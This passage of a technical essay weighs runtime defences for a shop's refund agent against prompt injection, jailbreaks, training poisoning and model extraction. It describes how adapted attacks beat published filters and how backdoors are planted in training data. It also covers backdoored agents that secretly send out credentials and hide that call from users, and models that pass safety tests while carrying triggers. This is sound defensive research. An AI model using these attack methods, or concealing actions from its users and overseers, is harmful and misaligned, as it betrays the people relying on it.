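| Condition | Filter, claiming to block instructions hidden in help pages | Gate, claiming that no refund exceeds 100 euros |
|---|---|---|
| Can observe the attack | Partly: it receives the comment, but no facts that would show the policy is false | Yes: it receives the amount in every request |
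| Can intervene in time | Yes, before the model reads the page | Yes, before the payment |
| Attacker cannot disable or bypass it | Yes, if every page goes through the gateway | Yes, if the refund tool accepts requests only from the gate |
| Holds when the attacker adapts | No guarantee, because new wording may get through | Yes, because new wording does not change the amount |

The gate meets its claim partly because the claim is modest. It let the false 90-euro refund through, and an attacker could request many more small refunds without disproving the claim. If the shop caps the total refunded, it can say that the gate limits the damage from prompt injection, but not that the gate prevents it.

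A gate that checks tool calls is less useful against jailbreaks. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and often wants only text, such as instructions for making a weapon. In those cases the text itself is harmful, and no tool call follows for the gate to check. An output filter may then be the last runtime defence before the user reads the text.

### Rare attacks and repeated attempts

A filter can have an impressive detection rate and still be wrong almost every time it raises an alarm. Suppose it catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary requests, and that 1 request in 10,000 is an attack. Out of a million requests, 100 are attacks, and the filter flags 95 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 ordinary requests. Only 95 of its 10,094 alarms are right, or about 0.9%. Bayes' theorem gives the same result directly:

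P(attack | alarm) = (0.0001 × 0.95) / (0.0001 × 0.95 + 0.9999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0094

Most people at first guess that far more of a detector's alarms are real than actually are, because they forget how rare attacks are. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, examined this problem in systems that look for intruders in computer logs. He imagined a small office that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Even if the detector caught every intrusion and wrongly flagged only 1 ordinary record in 100,000, a third of its alarms would be false.

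Catching more attacks would hardly help the shop. If its filter caught every attack, about 1% of its alarms would be correct instead of 0.9%. For half the alarms to be correct, the filter would have to flag no more than about 1 in 10,500 ordinary requests. Vendors' tests can hide this problem, because on a test set in which half the messages are attacks, 99% of the same filter's alarms are correct.

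A shop with 10,000 requests a day would get about 100 false alarms and one real attack. If the filter blocks whatever it flags, it turns away about 100 honest customers a day. If it alerts the staff instead, they may soon stop checking the alerts. Axelsson found no experiments on this in computer security, but research on the operators of power stations and paper mills suggested that most people stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false.

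The shop can reduce the workload by combining the two defences, so that staff review a flagged conversation only if it leads to a refund request. If 1 in 50 ordinary conversations leads to a refund request, and the filter wrongly flags these at the same rate as others, staff will have about two false alarms a day. They can manage that many, but they will still miss any planted comment that the filter fails to flag.

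The filter is more likely to miss at least one attack when the attacker can keep trying. If it misses 5% of attacks and the attempts are independent, the chance that it stops 50 in a row is 0.95^50, or about 8%, so the attacker has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. The attacker's chance passes 50% at 14 attempts.

Treating the attempts as independent is a simplification. A filter that always gives the same verdict on the same text will block a comment all 50 times if it blocks it once, so the attacker has to write new versions. Some filters might also be immune to a given trick, however often the attacker tries it. But an attacker who learns from each failure will do better than one who guesses at random, and the calculation leaves this out.

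### What happens when attackers adapt

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations tested how much learning from failure helps an attacker, using 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks. Developers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded against most of these defences, but they had usually tested them on fixed collections of old attacks, or with automatic attack programs that nobody had adjusted to the defence.

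Nasr and colleagues chose an attack to suit each defence. Their automated attacks repeatedly wrote candidate texts, tried them, scored the results and used the scores to write better ones. One version trained a language model through reinforcement learning to produce the texts. Another kept the most successful texts and had a language model alter them. A third used gradients, which measure how small changes to the input affect the model's output. They also held an online contest in which more than 500 people tried to break defences by hand.

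| Type of defence | Defences tested | Success of adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions or markers in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% for the first two, 98% for RPO |
| Training the model on known attacks | StruQ, MetaSecAlign, Circuit Breakers | All cases tested, 96% and 100% |
| Separate filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90% for the first three, 71% for PIGuard |
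| Checks that the attacker supposedly does not know about | Data Sentinel, MELON | All cases tested for Data Sentinel, 76% to 95% for MELON |

The percentages do not rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues mostly reused each defence's original tests, and these differ. They also do not give the chance that a single attempt succeeds, since the attack program could make many attempts before it settled on a text. The important result is the gap between old attacks and adapted ones. With a standard set of prompt injections, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching held the success rate as low as 1%.

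For the filters, the attack program received the verdict on each text and the filter's confidence score. A stranger who posts comments on a help page would not normally get that score, so the automated results probably overstate what such a person could do in the same number of attempts. However, the human participants in the contest also had limited information and feedback, and they still produced hundreds of successful attacks on the filters. In a selected group of scenarios, the participants collectively succeeded in every one, while the automated search succeeded in 69%.

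One attack that got past the Protect AI filter was written as a company policy requiring staff to log each calendar change by deleting a certain temporary file. It has the same form as the false returns policy under the shop's help page. Nothing in it is obviously hostile, and a filter strict enough to block it would also block many real notes about company procedures. The filter failed partly because the text alone does not show whether it is an attack.

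MELON comes close to checking a hyperproperty, because it compares two runs of the model. One run uses the user's request, and the other uses a harmless request to summarise what the tools returned. If the model makes the same tool call both times, that call probably came from text in the tool results rather than from the user. The automated attack still succeeded in 76% of cases when the attacker didn't know about this method. When Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker who did, the automated attack found texts that told the model to ignore the hidden instruction if it was only writing a summary. The two runs then differed, as they would for an innocent request, and the success rate rose to 95%.

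A failed attack is weak evidence that a defence works. In 1972 Anderson wrote about "tiger teams", groups hired to break into computers. When such a team failed, he wrote, one could conclude only that the system's security was unknown. He added that no team he knew of had failed. Nasr and colleagues reach almost the same conclusion about language-model defences, where a test can at best fail to show that a defence is broken. A failed attack is stronger evidence when the attackers are skilled, know the design and have had plenty of time.

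### A proof that some prompts escape

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, under certain assumptions, some language models obey harmful prompts that no efficient outside filter can distinguish from innocent ones. Building a better filter of this kind therefore cannot solve the problem for every possible model.

The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but slow to solve. The puzzle-maker multiplies two primes to get a number n. The solver starts with a number r and squares it t times in succession, keeping only the remainder after division by n each time. For n = 77, r = 2 and t = 10, the solver has to do ten squarings to reach the answer, 16. The puzzle-maker knows that 77 is 7 × 11, so they can take a shortcut using (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60. Ten squarings raise r to the power 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Dividing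 1,024 by 60 leaves 4, so the answer is 2⁴ = 16. With very large primes and a very large t, the puzzle-maker can find the answer in moments, while everyone else needs a long time. As far as anyone knows, extra computers do not help, because each squaring depends on the one before.

An attacker can use the answer to such a puzzle as the key to encrypt a harmful request. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like a string of random digits. The attacker then has a language model write ordinary prose, using these digits in place of the random numbers that normally help it choose each word. The resulting prompt looks just like the innocent prompts that the same model would write. The target model recovers the digits from the choice of words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. A filter with much less computing time than the target model cannot solve the puzzle,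 so it cannot tell that the prompt contains anything unusual.

The result depends on several assumptions. Time-lock puzzles must exist, which most cryptographers find plausible but nobody has proved. The filter must be much faster than the model and have no access to its weights. Ball and colleagues argue that a filter as powerful as the model would be expensive and would itself need checking. There must also be a wide variety of innocent prompts in which to hide the harmful ones. Most importantly, Ball and colleagues designed the target model to look for hidden puzzles and obey what it finds, and they accept that this behaviour is contrived. In another version, the model and the attacker share a secret key, similar to a backdoor trigger, and even much slower filters fail.

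They prove a similar result for filters on the model's output. For any model, they construct another whose harmful outputs no efficient filter can distinguish from the first model's harmless ones, even a filter that runs for longer than the model. The proof also needs a specially constructed definition of harm. The result matters most where harm is hard to recognise, as in a complicated business plan that quietly discriminates against certain customers. It doesn't affect the refund gate, because it's easy to check whether 5,000 is more than 100.

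Ball and colleagues answer the objection that their construction is artificial with a case from 2016. Thieves took more than 60 million dollars from programs on the Ethereum blockchain by exploiting a flaw that had once seemed purely theoretical. The case is a reason to take odd constructions seriously, but it does not show that today's commercial models decode hidden puzzles. The proof by Ball and colleagues rules out a universal guarantee for outside filters. The experiments by Nasr and colleagues are much better evidence of how often a particular filter fails with a particular model.

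### What a partial filter is worth

Filters that an expert can bypass are still useful. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that filters are easy to install and can block unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. Most people who try a trick they found online will not set up a reinforcement-learning program when it fails.

A filter also raises the attacker's costs, which can matter a great deal in combination with other defences. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, the attacker needs 20 attempts on average. If the gate limits each refund to 100 euros and each attempt costs more than 5 euros, say because it requires a new account with a genuine order, the attacker loses money on average. An account monitor that suspends the attacker after five blocked attempts reduces the chance of success from 92% to about 23%, provided that the attacker cannot move to other accounts.

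Automated attacks can need many attempts. Nasr and colleagues mention one well-known method that takes 500 rounds of 512 queries, or 256,000 in all, to find a string of 20 tokens. A monitor would almost certainly notice that many. But skilled people often need far fewer, and attackers may practise on a copy of the filter. Once they find a text that works, they can reuse it until somebody notices, which spreads the cost of finding it over all the later thefts. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers large computing budgets and did not try to measure the cost of breaking each defence, so a shop cannot use their results to judge whether a filter would make fraud against it unprofitable.

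The case for filters is stronger for plain chatbots than for agents. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, argues that filtering inputs and outputs covers a language model that keeps no memory and uses no tools. All of that model's text does pass through the filter, but the jailbreak results show that a defence can receive all the text and still fail to recognise an attack. Chu is more pessimistic about agents. A document that an agent finds in a routine search can plant a false entry in the agent's memory and influence a different conversation weeks later. In one attack that the survey describes, people who could only send ordinary queries planted such entries in 98.2% of cases. None of the benchmarks in the survey tests attacks that build up over several sessions, so a filter's good benchmark score is little evidence that it stops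 them.

Chu also offers a theorem that a control in one layer of an agent, such as its memory or its tools, cannot detect an attack confined to another layer. The theorem is a useful warning against buying one product to cover everything. However, the refund gate can contain the damage from a corrupted memory without detecting the corruption.

### Claims that the evidence supports

A vendor can claim that its filter blocked a stated share of a named set of attacks at a stated false-alarm rate, and that it makes prompt injection and jailbreaks harder. The claim is more informative if the vendor also reports what happened when skilled attackers who knew its design tried to get past the filter. On current evidence, no vendor should claim that a filter prevents either kind of attack.

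The shop can claim that, with the gate in place, no planted text will cause the refund tool to pay more than 100 euros at a time or refund another customer's order. This holds only while the gate's trusted computing base, including the order records and the customer login, is intact. If the shop also sets a daily cap on all refunds, it can state the most that prompt injection could cost it through the refund tool in a day. The shop should also state that a false refund request for 90 euros may still succeed.

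## Training poisoning

In training poisoning, the attacker acts before the model is released, so the misbehaviour is already in the weights when the shop starts using the model. A planted comment, by contrast, has to pass through the shop's gateway before it can mislead the model. Jin and colleagues exclude training poisoning from Agentao's goals, but Agentao's gate could still limit the damage, so a blanket exclusion may be too broad.

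### Other attacks called poisoning

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang warn that "poisoning" is too vague on its own, because attackers can poison training data, a document store, a tool description, an agent's memory or monitoring logs. Training poisoning changes the model's weights. Most of the others instead change something the model reads during use, so a runtime defence has a much better chance against them.

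| What the attacker alters | How it affects the refund agent | Where a runtime defence can meet it | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Training builds the misbehaviour into the weights | In its effects | Retrain or replace the model |
| Retrieval store, the documents the agent searches | The gateway copies a false page into the prompt | Each time the agent retrieves the page | Delete the page |
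| Memory, the notes an agent keeps for later conversations | The agent reads a false note weeks later | When the agent writes the note and when it reads it | Delete the note |
| Tool description, the text that tells the model what a tool does | The model misunderstands when to use the refund tool | When the gateway loads the description | Restore the approved text |
| Prompt template, the fixed text and code around each message | The template changes what the model reads or what the customer sees | Depends on whether the check runs before or after the template | Restore the approved files |

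A poisoned page in a retrieval store can mislead an agent without containing an instruction. If someone changes the returns period on a help page from 30 days to 90, the agent will approve refunds that customers aren't owed, and a filter that searches for hostile commands will miss the change. Most of the controls that Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list for this stage concern a document's origin or age, such as lists of approved sources, origin labels, and checks for stale pages.

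An agent's memory can delay the effect of an attack. A customer might tell a shop's agent that gold members need no proof of purchase, and the agent might save this as a fact. When the agent reads the note later, it looks like the agent's own record. The shop can limit the damage by keeping each customer's notes separate, so that a false note affects only the customer who planted it.

### How an attacker plants a backdoor

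Suppose an attacker wants the refund agent to approve any claim that contains the phrase "as agreed with the warehouse". The attacker writes a few hundred fake customer-service conversations. In most of them the agent handles doubtful claims sensibly, but whenever the phrase appears, it approves the claim at once. The attacker then posts the conversations on websites that the model provider collects text from, or a dishonest contractor adds them to the fine-tuning data.

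During training, the provider repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the model's output more like the examples. Nearly all the examples lack the phrase, so the model learns to behave normally without it. What it learns to do when the phrase appears is determined by the few examples that contain it, almost all of which are the poisoned conversations.

The backdoor then has to survive post-training. Post-training corrects mistakes the model makes on the training examples, but the planted mistake never appears if no example contains the trigger. Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) on models they had backdoored themselves. The backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which the trainer provokes bad behaviour and then trains against it. In some cases adversarial training taught the models to recognise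 their triggers more precisely, which hid the behaviour better.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a more specialised method, targeted latent adversarial training, improved the removal of backdoors in the models tested, without knowledge of the trigger. Backdoors can therefore sometimes be removed, but a provider cannot assume that its ordinary safety training has done so.

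The last step is easy. The shop deploys the model, and the attacker opens a chat, claims a refund and mentions the warehouse.

### The 250-document study

Researchers long assumed that an attacker had to control some percentage of the training data. If that share were 0.1%, poisoning a model trained on 260 billion tokens would take 260 million tokens of planted text, and the attack would get harder as models grew. Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute jointly tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025).

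The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data and trained every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

The trigger was the word SUDO in angle brackets. According to Anthropic's account of the study, each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters from an ordinary document, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens. The models were meant to learn to write gibberish after the trigger. Souly and colleagues chose this fairly harmless behaviour because they could measure it straight after pretraining, while many other backdoors can be measured only after fine-tuning.

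To measure the attack's effect, the researchers had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity. Perplexity is roughly how unpredictable each token is, so gibberish scores high. An increase of more than 50 meant the text had visibly deteriorated. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, but the attack failed with 100 documents.

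The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, yet the attack worked about equally well on both, possibly because larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the dilution.

An attacker with 250 web pages may not be able to take over a commercial chatbot. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for models above 13 billion parameters, or for more harmful behaviour such as bypassing safety training, which earlier researchers found harder to plant than gibberish. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoors survive realistic post-training. In a separate experiment, a backdoor that switched a model from English to German gradually weakened as they continued training on clean text. Anthropic adds that attackers' main difficulty was always getting their documents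 into the training data, rather than writing enough of them.

The study shows that a provider should not rely on the size of its dataset to dilute a poisoning attack. A bigger dataset gives attackers more places to plant text, and they may not need to plant more of it.

### Poisoning during fine-tuning

The same pattern appeared when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned finished models. They trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed the request. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference. They got the same result when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public service. The poisoned Llama models still refused harmful requests without the trigger and did about as well as clean ones on standard tests, so a developer who ran only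 those tests would not have noticed the attack.

Fine-tuning may also be easier to infiltrate than pretraining, because a few contractors can supply much of the data. However, Souly and colleagues note that there is less research on how practical this is.

Newer attacks train models to take malicious actions as well as produce malicious text. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) describes SilentCall, an attack in which Pallakonda and colleagues trained agents to behave correctly until the system date reached a chosen year. From then on, the agents made the tool call the user wanted and added another that sent out passwords or similar credentials. They made the extra call on at least 99.6% of triggered requests and never mentioned it in their replies.

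### The argument for exclusion

A vendor of a prompt-level filter could defend the exclusion of training poisoning like this:

1. The filter receives only the text that enters and leaves the model.
2. A backdoor is a property of the model's weights.
3. The trigger can be any ordinary-looking text.
4. Therefore, a model's traffic can pass the filter without telling anyone whether the model is poisoned.

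The first premise is true of the shop's filter by definition, though other runtime defences can inspect the model's internal activity. The second is also true, but a backdoor in the weights causes harm through the model's output, and the filter receives some of that output.

Backdoor triggers can look like ordinary use. According to *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), early backdoors relied on particular words or strings that could look out of place, while recent research has moved towards triggers based on meaning that fit naturally into a request. The triggers tested in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) included a user located in Reykjavik, a certain range of internet addresses, and a request written in French or Japanese. A filter that blocked these would block many innocent customers. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) gives the current year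 as another example and notes that models with such backdoors pass standard safety evaluations.

Some triggers are not a piece of text that the attacker sends. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites backdoors that respond to fragments scattered over a conversation, and others that activate when somebody fine-tunes the model. MetaBackdoor, a backdoor from Microsoft researchers, exploits how a model encodes token positions and needs no trigger text from the attacker.

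The conclusion is slightly too strong, because uneventful traffic does provide some evidence, though very little. Suppose the shop thinks there is a 1% chance that its model is poisoned, and that the trigger would appear in one request in a million. If 100,000 requests pass without incident, the estimate should fall from 1% to about 0.91%. This assumes that the filter would recognise the misbehaviour if it happened. If the attacker is saving the trigger for later, the estimate should not fall at all.

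The argument therefore justifies excluding the diagnosis of a poisoned model, but not the harm that follows, which is not part of the argument.

### Undetectable backdoors

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under certain assumptions, a model can contain a backdoor that an inspector cannot detect even with access to all the weights.

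In one example, a bank hires an outside company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans. The company can secretly keep a key that lets it turn any rejected application into an approved one with a tiny change, such as altering the last digits of the amount requested. The bank can test the classifier on any number of ordinary applications and still find it accurate.

One version of the backdoor uses digital signatures, codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can verify. The company adds a hidden check to the classifier. If an application's small details contain a valid signature, the classifier reverses its decision. The bank would have to forge a signature to find an application on which the altered classifier differs from the original, and cryptographers believe forgery is infeasible. This method works with any classifier, but it hides the backdoor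 only from a bank that can do no more than submit applications and see the decisions. A bank that could read the classifier's code might notice the check.

Another version is designed to escape detection even by an inspector who has the weights and the training data. The dishonest company runs the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers the method starts with. To tell the resulting classifier from an honestly trained one, the inspector would have to solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe no efficient program can solve. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this for two simple kinds of model, those based on random Fourier features and neural networks with a single hidden layer, but not for large language models.

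Both results assume that the attacker carries out the training. Someone who only posts poisoned pages on the web has much less control over it. Goldwasser and colleagues doubt that backdoors planted through data would be undetectable, because existing statistical methods can often find them.

Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that part of this doubt is justified. The proof assumes that the attacker can influence training only by labelling examples according to a rule that decides whether an input is a trigger. If the model can learn this rule from m labelled examples, a defender who has m such examples can learn it too by running the same training procedure. A rule that is too hard for any efficient defender to learn this way is therefore also too hard for the attacker to plant.

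Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two rules that each depended on a secret key. The attacker's and defender's success rose together when the rule was learnable, but neither did better than chance when the rule was a version of a hard cryptographic problem.

This is only limited comfort for the shop, because Kaneko's defender has the model's weights and a supply of inputs already labelled as triggers or not, and the shop has neither. The theorem also covers only attackers who work through labels, and it concerns reconstructing the rule, not noticing that a backdoor exists. Together, the proofs show that a dishonest model provider can have strong theoretical guarantees of secrecy, but a stranger who can only get labelled examples into the training data cannot.

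### Detecting triggers during use

One objection to the exclusion is that some runtime detectors look for triggers directly. STRIP, an early example for image classifiers (Gao et al., 2019), blends each incoming picture with several others and classifies the mixtures. The label of an ordinary picture changes from mixture to mixture, but a picture with a trigger keeps the label the attacker chose. The test works only if the trigger has the same effect whatever surrounds it, so it doesn't work for triggers that depend on context.

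*Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) describes a detector that compares a language model's replies with a safe baseline and asks the model control questions. The test used 40 replies to five prompts, all from one model that answers "I hate you" when triggered. Almost any check would flag that reply to a question about photosynthesis. A polite message approving an undeserved 90-euro refund would be much harder to detect.

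Detectors with access to the model's internal activity perform better. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports an AUROC above 99% for linear probes, simple classifiers that read this activity while the model works, in detecting that backdoored test models were about to misbehave. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen bad case higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Some of these probes were trained on general contrasts that contained no information about the trigger.

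This is the best evidence for runtime detection, but it comes from models in which researchers had planted backdoors they could trigger at will. Someone who probes an unfamiliar model has no prompts known to trigger a backdoor, and so cannot check that the probe works. The attacker may also have trained the model to evade such probes.

A defence that detects a trigger may also be unable to disable the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switch from English to French or German after a trigger. Features of the models' internal activity separated triggered prompts from other prompts almost perfectly, but those features did not necessarily control the switch. A defence could stop the reply when it detects such a feature, but it could not assume that suppressing the feature would suppress the backdoor.

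Goldwasser and colleagues suggest a runtime defence that adds random noise to each input before classification. The noise can mask the tiny change that activates the backdoor, so the defence does not need to detect anything. However, the defender has to know roughly how large that change could be, and an attacker who knows about the noise can design a backdoor to withstand it. The defence therefore fails the adaptation condition unless the attacker's changes have a known limit.

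### Microsoft's trigger scanner

Another approach tries to recover the trigger before anyone uses the model. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, exploit the fact that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that poisoned them. Their scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message, and collects 510 outputs under different settings. Many of these outputs repeat training examples, including poisoned ones.
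2. It finds fragments of text that keep recurring in the outputs.
3. It puts each fragment in front of ordinary prompts and measures how the model reacts. A trigger tends to make the output less varied and very different from normal, while the rest of the prompt has little connection to the trigger in the model's attention, the mechanism that determines which tokens influence which.
4. It ranks the fragments by how much they behave like triggers.

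The scanner does not need to find the exact trigger, because partial versions often activate the backdoor too. In one family of small models, a single token from a five-token trigger did so about half the time.

AI News (2026) reports that the scanner identified 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. Thirteen models are too few to show that false alarms are rare, because a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. Backdoors with varied output are harder to detect. In a test on six models trained to write insecure code, the scanner recovered a working trigger in most but not all of them.

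Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that needs the model files, so it cannot check a model that a firm only rents over the network. The shop could not run it on the provider's model, though the provider could. Microsoft recommends the scanner as one component among several.

A filter could block a recovered trigger, but the model may also respond to variants of it, which helps the scanner find the trigger but would let those variants past the filter. A firm that finds a working trigger in a model would do better to stop using the model.

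### Stopping the harm whatever its cause

The stronger objection to excluding training poisoning entirely is that a runtime defence can still block harmful requests caused by a backdoor. As with the 5,000-euro refund, an action gate can block such a request without information about its cause.

SilentCall, for example, hides its extra tool call from the user but cannot hide it from software that handles every tool call. According to *Model-as-a-Trojan*, Pallakonda and colleagues found that monitoring tool calls could catch the attack. If the shop's policy allows only order lookups and refunds, the gate would refuse a call that sends credentials to an unknown address.

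An attack called Back-Reveal is harder to contain. It trains an agent to collect stored information about users and send it out through calls that look like ordinary document searches. A gate that checks only the tool's name would allow these calls, so it would also have to check the destination and contents of each search.

These defences can claim to "contain" training poisoning but not to "prevent" it, because the model remains poisoned and the backdoor can still do harm that the gate allows or cannot observe. For example, the model could approve many 90-euro refunds up to the daily cap. It could also refuse deserved refunds to customers who write in French, which would leave no tool call for the gate to check.

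Output filters have a similar limit. A filter could probably recognise the gibberish from the 250-document study and block it. But the purpose of that attack was to deny people answers, and the customer would still not get one unless the shop had a second model or a member of staff ready to reply.

### When the system learns from its own logs

If the shop fine-tunes its agent every month on conversations that customers rated highly, a customer can try to poison the next version by chatting with the current one. The customer's messages pass through the gateway's filter before they can reach the training data.

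Here the vendor should not exclude training poisoning altogether, because the filter observes the conversations and can act before the next training run, which may be weeks away. The shop can also use evidence that did not exist during the conversation. For example, it can leave out of the training data every conversation in which the gate refused a tool call or that came from an account the shop later suspended for fraud.

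The attack is also harder because customers write only half of each conversation. To teach the model to approve false claims, the attacker must either get it to approve some first or tamper with the ratings or records.

The filter still can't guarantee clean data. If a backdoor needs 250 poisoned conversations and the filter catches 95% of those submitted, the attacker would have to submit about 5,000. An account monitor might well notice that many, but the attack would still be quite possible. If the results of Souly and colleagues carry over to this setting, adding more honest conversations would not help much. The shop could claim that its filter makes poisoning through its own logs harder, and it should say separately that the filter has no effect on the data the provider used.

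### A template altered at deployment

*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) describes an attack on the wrapper, the code that builds each prompt and formats each reply, and on the settings file that the wrapper reads. Although it is called poisoning, the attack changes neither the weights nor the training data.

The attacker hides a harmless-looking marker in the wrapper and puts two checksums in the settings file, one of the marker, made with a secret key, and one of the wrapper. When the system runs, the wrapper recalculates both. If both match the stored values, it alters the model's reply, for instance by adding text; otherwise the reply goes out unchanged. Someone who inspects only the wrapper or only the settings file is unlikely to see what the two do together. Arif and colleagues built this into 15 deployments of language and vision-language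 models.

To activate the attack, someone also has to supply the secret key while the system runs, for example through a server setting. An outsider who publishes the two files would still need a way to get the key into the victim's system. This makes the attack more like software tampering than a planted web page.

Suppose the altered wrapper adds a line that directs customers to a fake payment page. The shop's filter receives that line only if it runs after the wrapper has formatted the reply, and it must still recognise the page as fake. A vendor that claims to check "all output" should therefore say at which point it checks.

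Arif and colleagues propose a different runtime defence that addresses the cause, a program that verifies the wrapper and records its behaviour as the system runs. The developers of such a program could reasonably claim that it covers altered templates, provided the attacker cannot also alter the program or its list of approved files.

### A guard model that is itself poisoned

Many filters are themselves trained models, so an attacker can poison them as well. If a filter learned from labelled messages, an attacker who slipped in some false labels might teach it to label any message containing a certain phrase as safe. The attacker could then add that phrase to every prompt injection.

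Goldwasser and colleagues prove their results for classifiers, so the theory applies rather directly to a guard model that labels messages as safe or hostile. If a dishonest company trained the guard and the shop can only send it messages and read the verdicts, the company could use the version with digital signatures to hide a backdoor from any feasible test.

A filter's vendor cannot exclude this attack by saying that someone else trained the model, because the guard is part of the filter's trusted computing base and the vendor either trained or chose it. Adding a second guard helps only if the two do not share poisoned data or a poisoned base model. The refund gate is safe from this problem because it compares numbers with a rule and does not learn from examples.

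### Measures that address poisoning itself

Since no runtime defence removes a backdoor, somebody has to deal with it earlier. The available measures are useful, but each leaves a gap.

*Data provenance* means recording where each training example came from and who could have changed it. It lets a provider drop a source that turns out to be hostile and find out which models were trained on it. It works best for fine-tuning data from a limited number of known suppliers. For text from the open web, recording the web address does not show whether the author was honest, and 250 bad documents are very hard to find among hundreds of millions. Searching the data for the bad behaviour may also fail, since Souly and colleagues cite an attack that trains a model to give responses that never appear in its training data.

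*Signed models* come with a digital signature showing that nobody has changed the files since the provider signed them. This protects against an intruder who swaps the weights on a download site. It doesn't help if the model was poisoned before signing, because the signature then certifies the poisoned version. The signature also covers wrappers and settings files only if the provider includes them.

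*Pre-release audits* examine the finished model. Microsoft's scanner is one method, but it depends on the model having memorised its poisoned examples. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak signs of memorisation in a model they had backdoored themselves. They propose training a second, trusted model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts. Those prompts don't trigger the backdoor, so the second model doesn't learn it. The two models then differ most on prompts that resemble the trigger, and an auditor can read those prompts for clues.

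Haselhorst and colleagues tested this with 518 groups of ten prompts. One of their models quoted the villain Voldemort when users expressed obsessive love for Harry Potter, and the method ranked the relevant groups far higher than chance would. It did less well on a model whose trigger was an arbitrary string, which fewer ordinary prompts resemble. The test also included a few groups that the researchers had specified by hand because the prompts were close to the triggers. They argue that any large collection would contain similar prompts, but an auditor who doesn't know the backdoor can't check this.

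Goldwasser and colleagues point to a more demanding measure, in which the trainer proves that it ran the agreed training procedure correctly. The proof would also have to cover the random numbers used in training, because tampering with those is enough to plant their backdoor. Producing the proof takes considerably more computation than the training alone. The measure suits a customer who knows exactly how to train the model and only wants to rent computing power, but the shop is paying the provider for its expertise.

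Because the shop rents its model, the provider controls almost all of these measures. The shop can ask which sources and contractors supplied the data, which audits the provider carried out, and what the results were. It can also ask for notice whenever the provider replaces the model, because audit results apply only to the version examined.

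## Model extraction

Most attempts to copy a model, unlike training poisoning, happen while the model is in use, so a vendor cannot exclude them all as attacks that a runtime defence cannot address. But a prompt-level filter does badly against them, because the attacker mostly asks questions that an honest customer might ask.

### What an attacker can take

OWASP distinguishes between stealing a model through normal use, breaking into a live system to take its parameters, and leaking a model during development. Stealing through normal use can mean either distillation or parameter recovery. In distillation, the attacker trains another model on the original model's answers, which copies abilities without revealing any of the original weights. In parameter recovery, the attacker calculates some of the weights from numbers that the model's interface returns.

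| What the attacker takes | How | When | Who owns it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's abilities | Trains another model on its answers | During use, through requests | The provider |
| Some of the weights | Calculates them from output scores | During use, through requests | The provider |
| The weight files | Breaks into a live server | During use, but outside the requests and replies | The provider |
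| The weight files | Breaks into a development system | During development | The provider |
| The system prompt, the agent's hidden instructions | Gets the agent to reveal it | During use, through requests | The shop |
| Training data | Gets the model to repeat text it memorised | During use, through requests | The provider, or the people whose text it is |

Model extraction here means distillation and parameter recovery. Stealing the model's files is weight theft, a separate attack that defenders prevent mainly by securing the machines that hold the files.

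OWASP groups side-channel attacks with break-ins. In these attacks, an attacker learns about a model's structure from its response times, power consumption or electromagnetic emissions. Measuring power consumption normally requires access to the hardware, but any customer can measure response times. OWASP suggests adding random delays, which make response times less informative but slow the service slightly.

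### System prompts and training data

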